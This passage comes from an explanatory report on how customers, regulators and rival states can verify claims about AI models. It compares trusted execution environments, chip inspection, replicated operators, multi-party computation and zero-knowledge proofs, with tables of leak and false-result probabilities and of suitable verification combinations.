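The Trustless TEE Initiative, which grew out of blockchain research, is the most ambitious of the three. It aims for a TEE that outsiders can check and that withstands attacks by people with physical access. It still appears to be at the research stage, with no chip that the credit-scoring company could use.

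Even a flawless public design doesn't show that the factory followed it. A dishonest worker or government could add a few transistors that leak the signing key. Inspectors can grind a chip down and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip, so they can only infer what the others contain. A dishonest company needs only one chip with a backdoor, and if that chip is in a batch of 1,000 and the inspectors destroy 30, they have a 3% chance of finding it.

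Even with an open design, whoever certifies the keys could forge quotes, just as Intel or AMD could.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special chips for verifying AI training would take six to ten years to design, certify and install. They expect open designs to take longer if rival countries first have to agree on them.

### More operators and less secrecy

Several of these alternatives have more than one party do the same work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that this makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely. If several operators run the same job and one is honest, its different answer exposes a false result from the others. But each operator has a copy of the secret, so any one of them can leak it.

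Suppose each of n operators independently has a 0.05 probability of being dishonest, and dishonest operators coordinate their false answers. A false result then passes only if all n operators are dishonest, but a single dishonest operator is enough to cause a leak.

| Operators | False result passes, 0.05ⁿ | Secret leaks, 1 − 0.95ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
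| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If the operators are in five countries, all five governments would have to cooperate to fake a result, but any one of them could seize the model.

Multi-party computation avoids this by splitting the data so that no single operator can read it. The operators compute on their pieces and exchange messages. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to this communication, which gets worse when the operators are far apart. Duddu and colleagues also object that the verifier has to take part and that the provider must retrain the model for each verifier. A zero-knowledge proof has neither drawback, because any number of people can check it and none of them receives the model.

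### Choosing a combination

A customer usually has no right to see the model and little influence over how the provider works. If the model is small, the customer can ask for a cryptographic proof. For a large model, an attestation quote from a well-guarded machine is more practical today, and proofs of a few randomly chosen answers could support it as they come to require less computation.

A regulator can enter buildings, demand records and appoint its own certifiers, so it is well suited to repeating part of the work. It can rely on attestation quotes for the parts it has no time to repeat.

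A state cannot rely on companies that a rival government can command, and neither side will hand over its best model. Cryptographic proofs suit this situation best, but they are not ready for the largest training runs. Until they are, inspectors from both sides would have to guard the machines and recorders, which requires more cooperation than many states would accept.

| Verifier | Suitable combination | Parties it still relies on |
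|---|---|---|
| Customer with a small model to check | Zero-knowledge proof of the score and the answers, and a certified test set | Dataset certifier, reviewers of the equations and the proof software |
| Customer with a large model to check | Quote from a machine at an operator with no stake in the model, and proofs of random answers where the provider offers them | Manufacturers, operator, certifiers |
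| Regulator | Reruns of random training steps and answers, quotes for the rest, and certifiers that it appoints and that use separate records | Its own staff and certifiers, and the manufacturers and operator for work it does not repeat |
| Rival state | Jointly guarded machines and network recorders, matching results on chips from both sides, and proofs of random training steps once these work at full scale | Its own inspectors, its own chip maker, and reviewers of the proof software |
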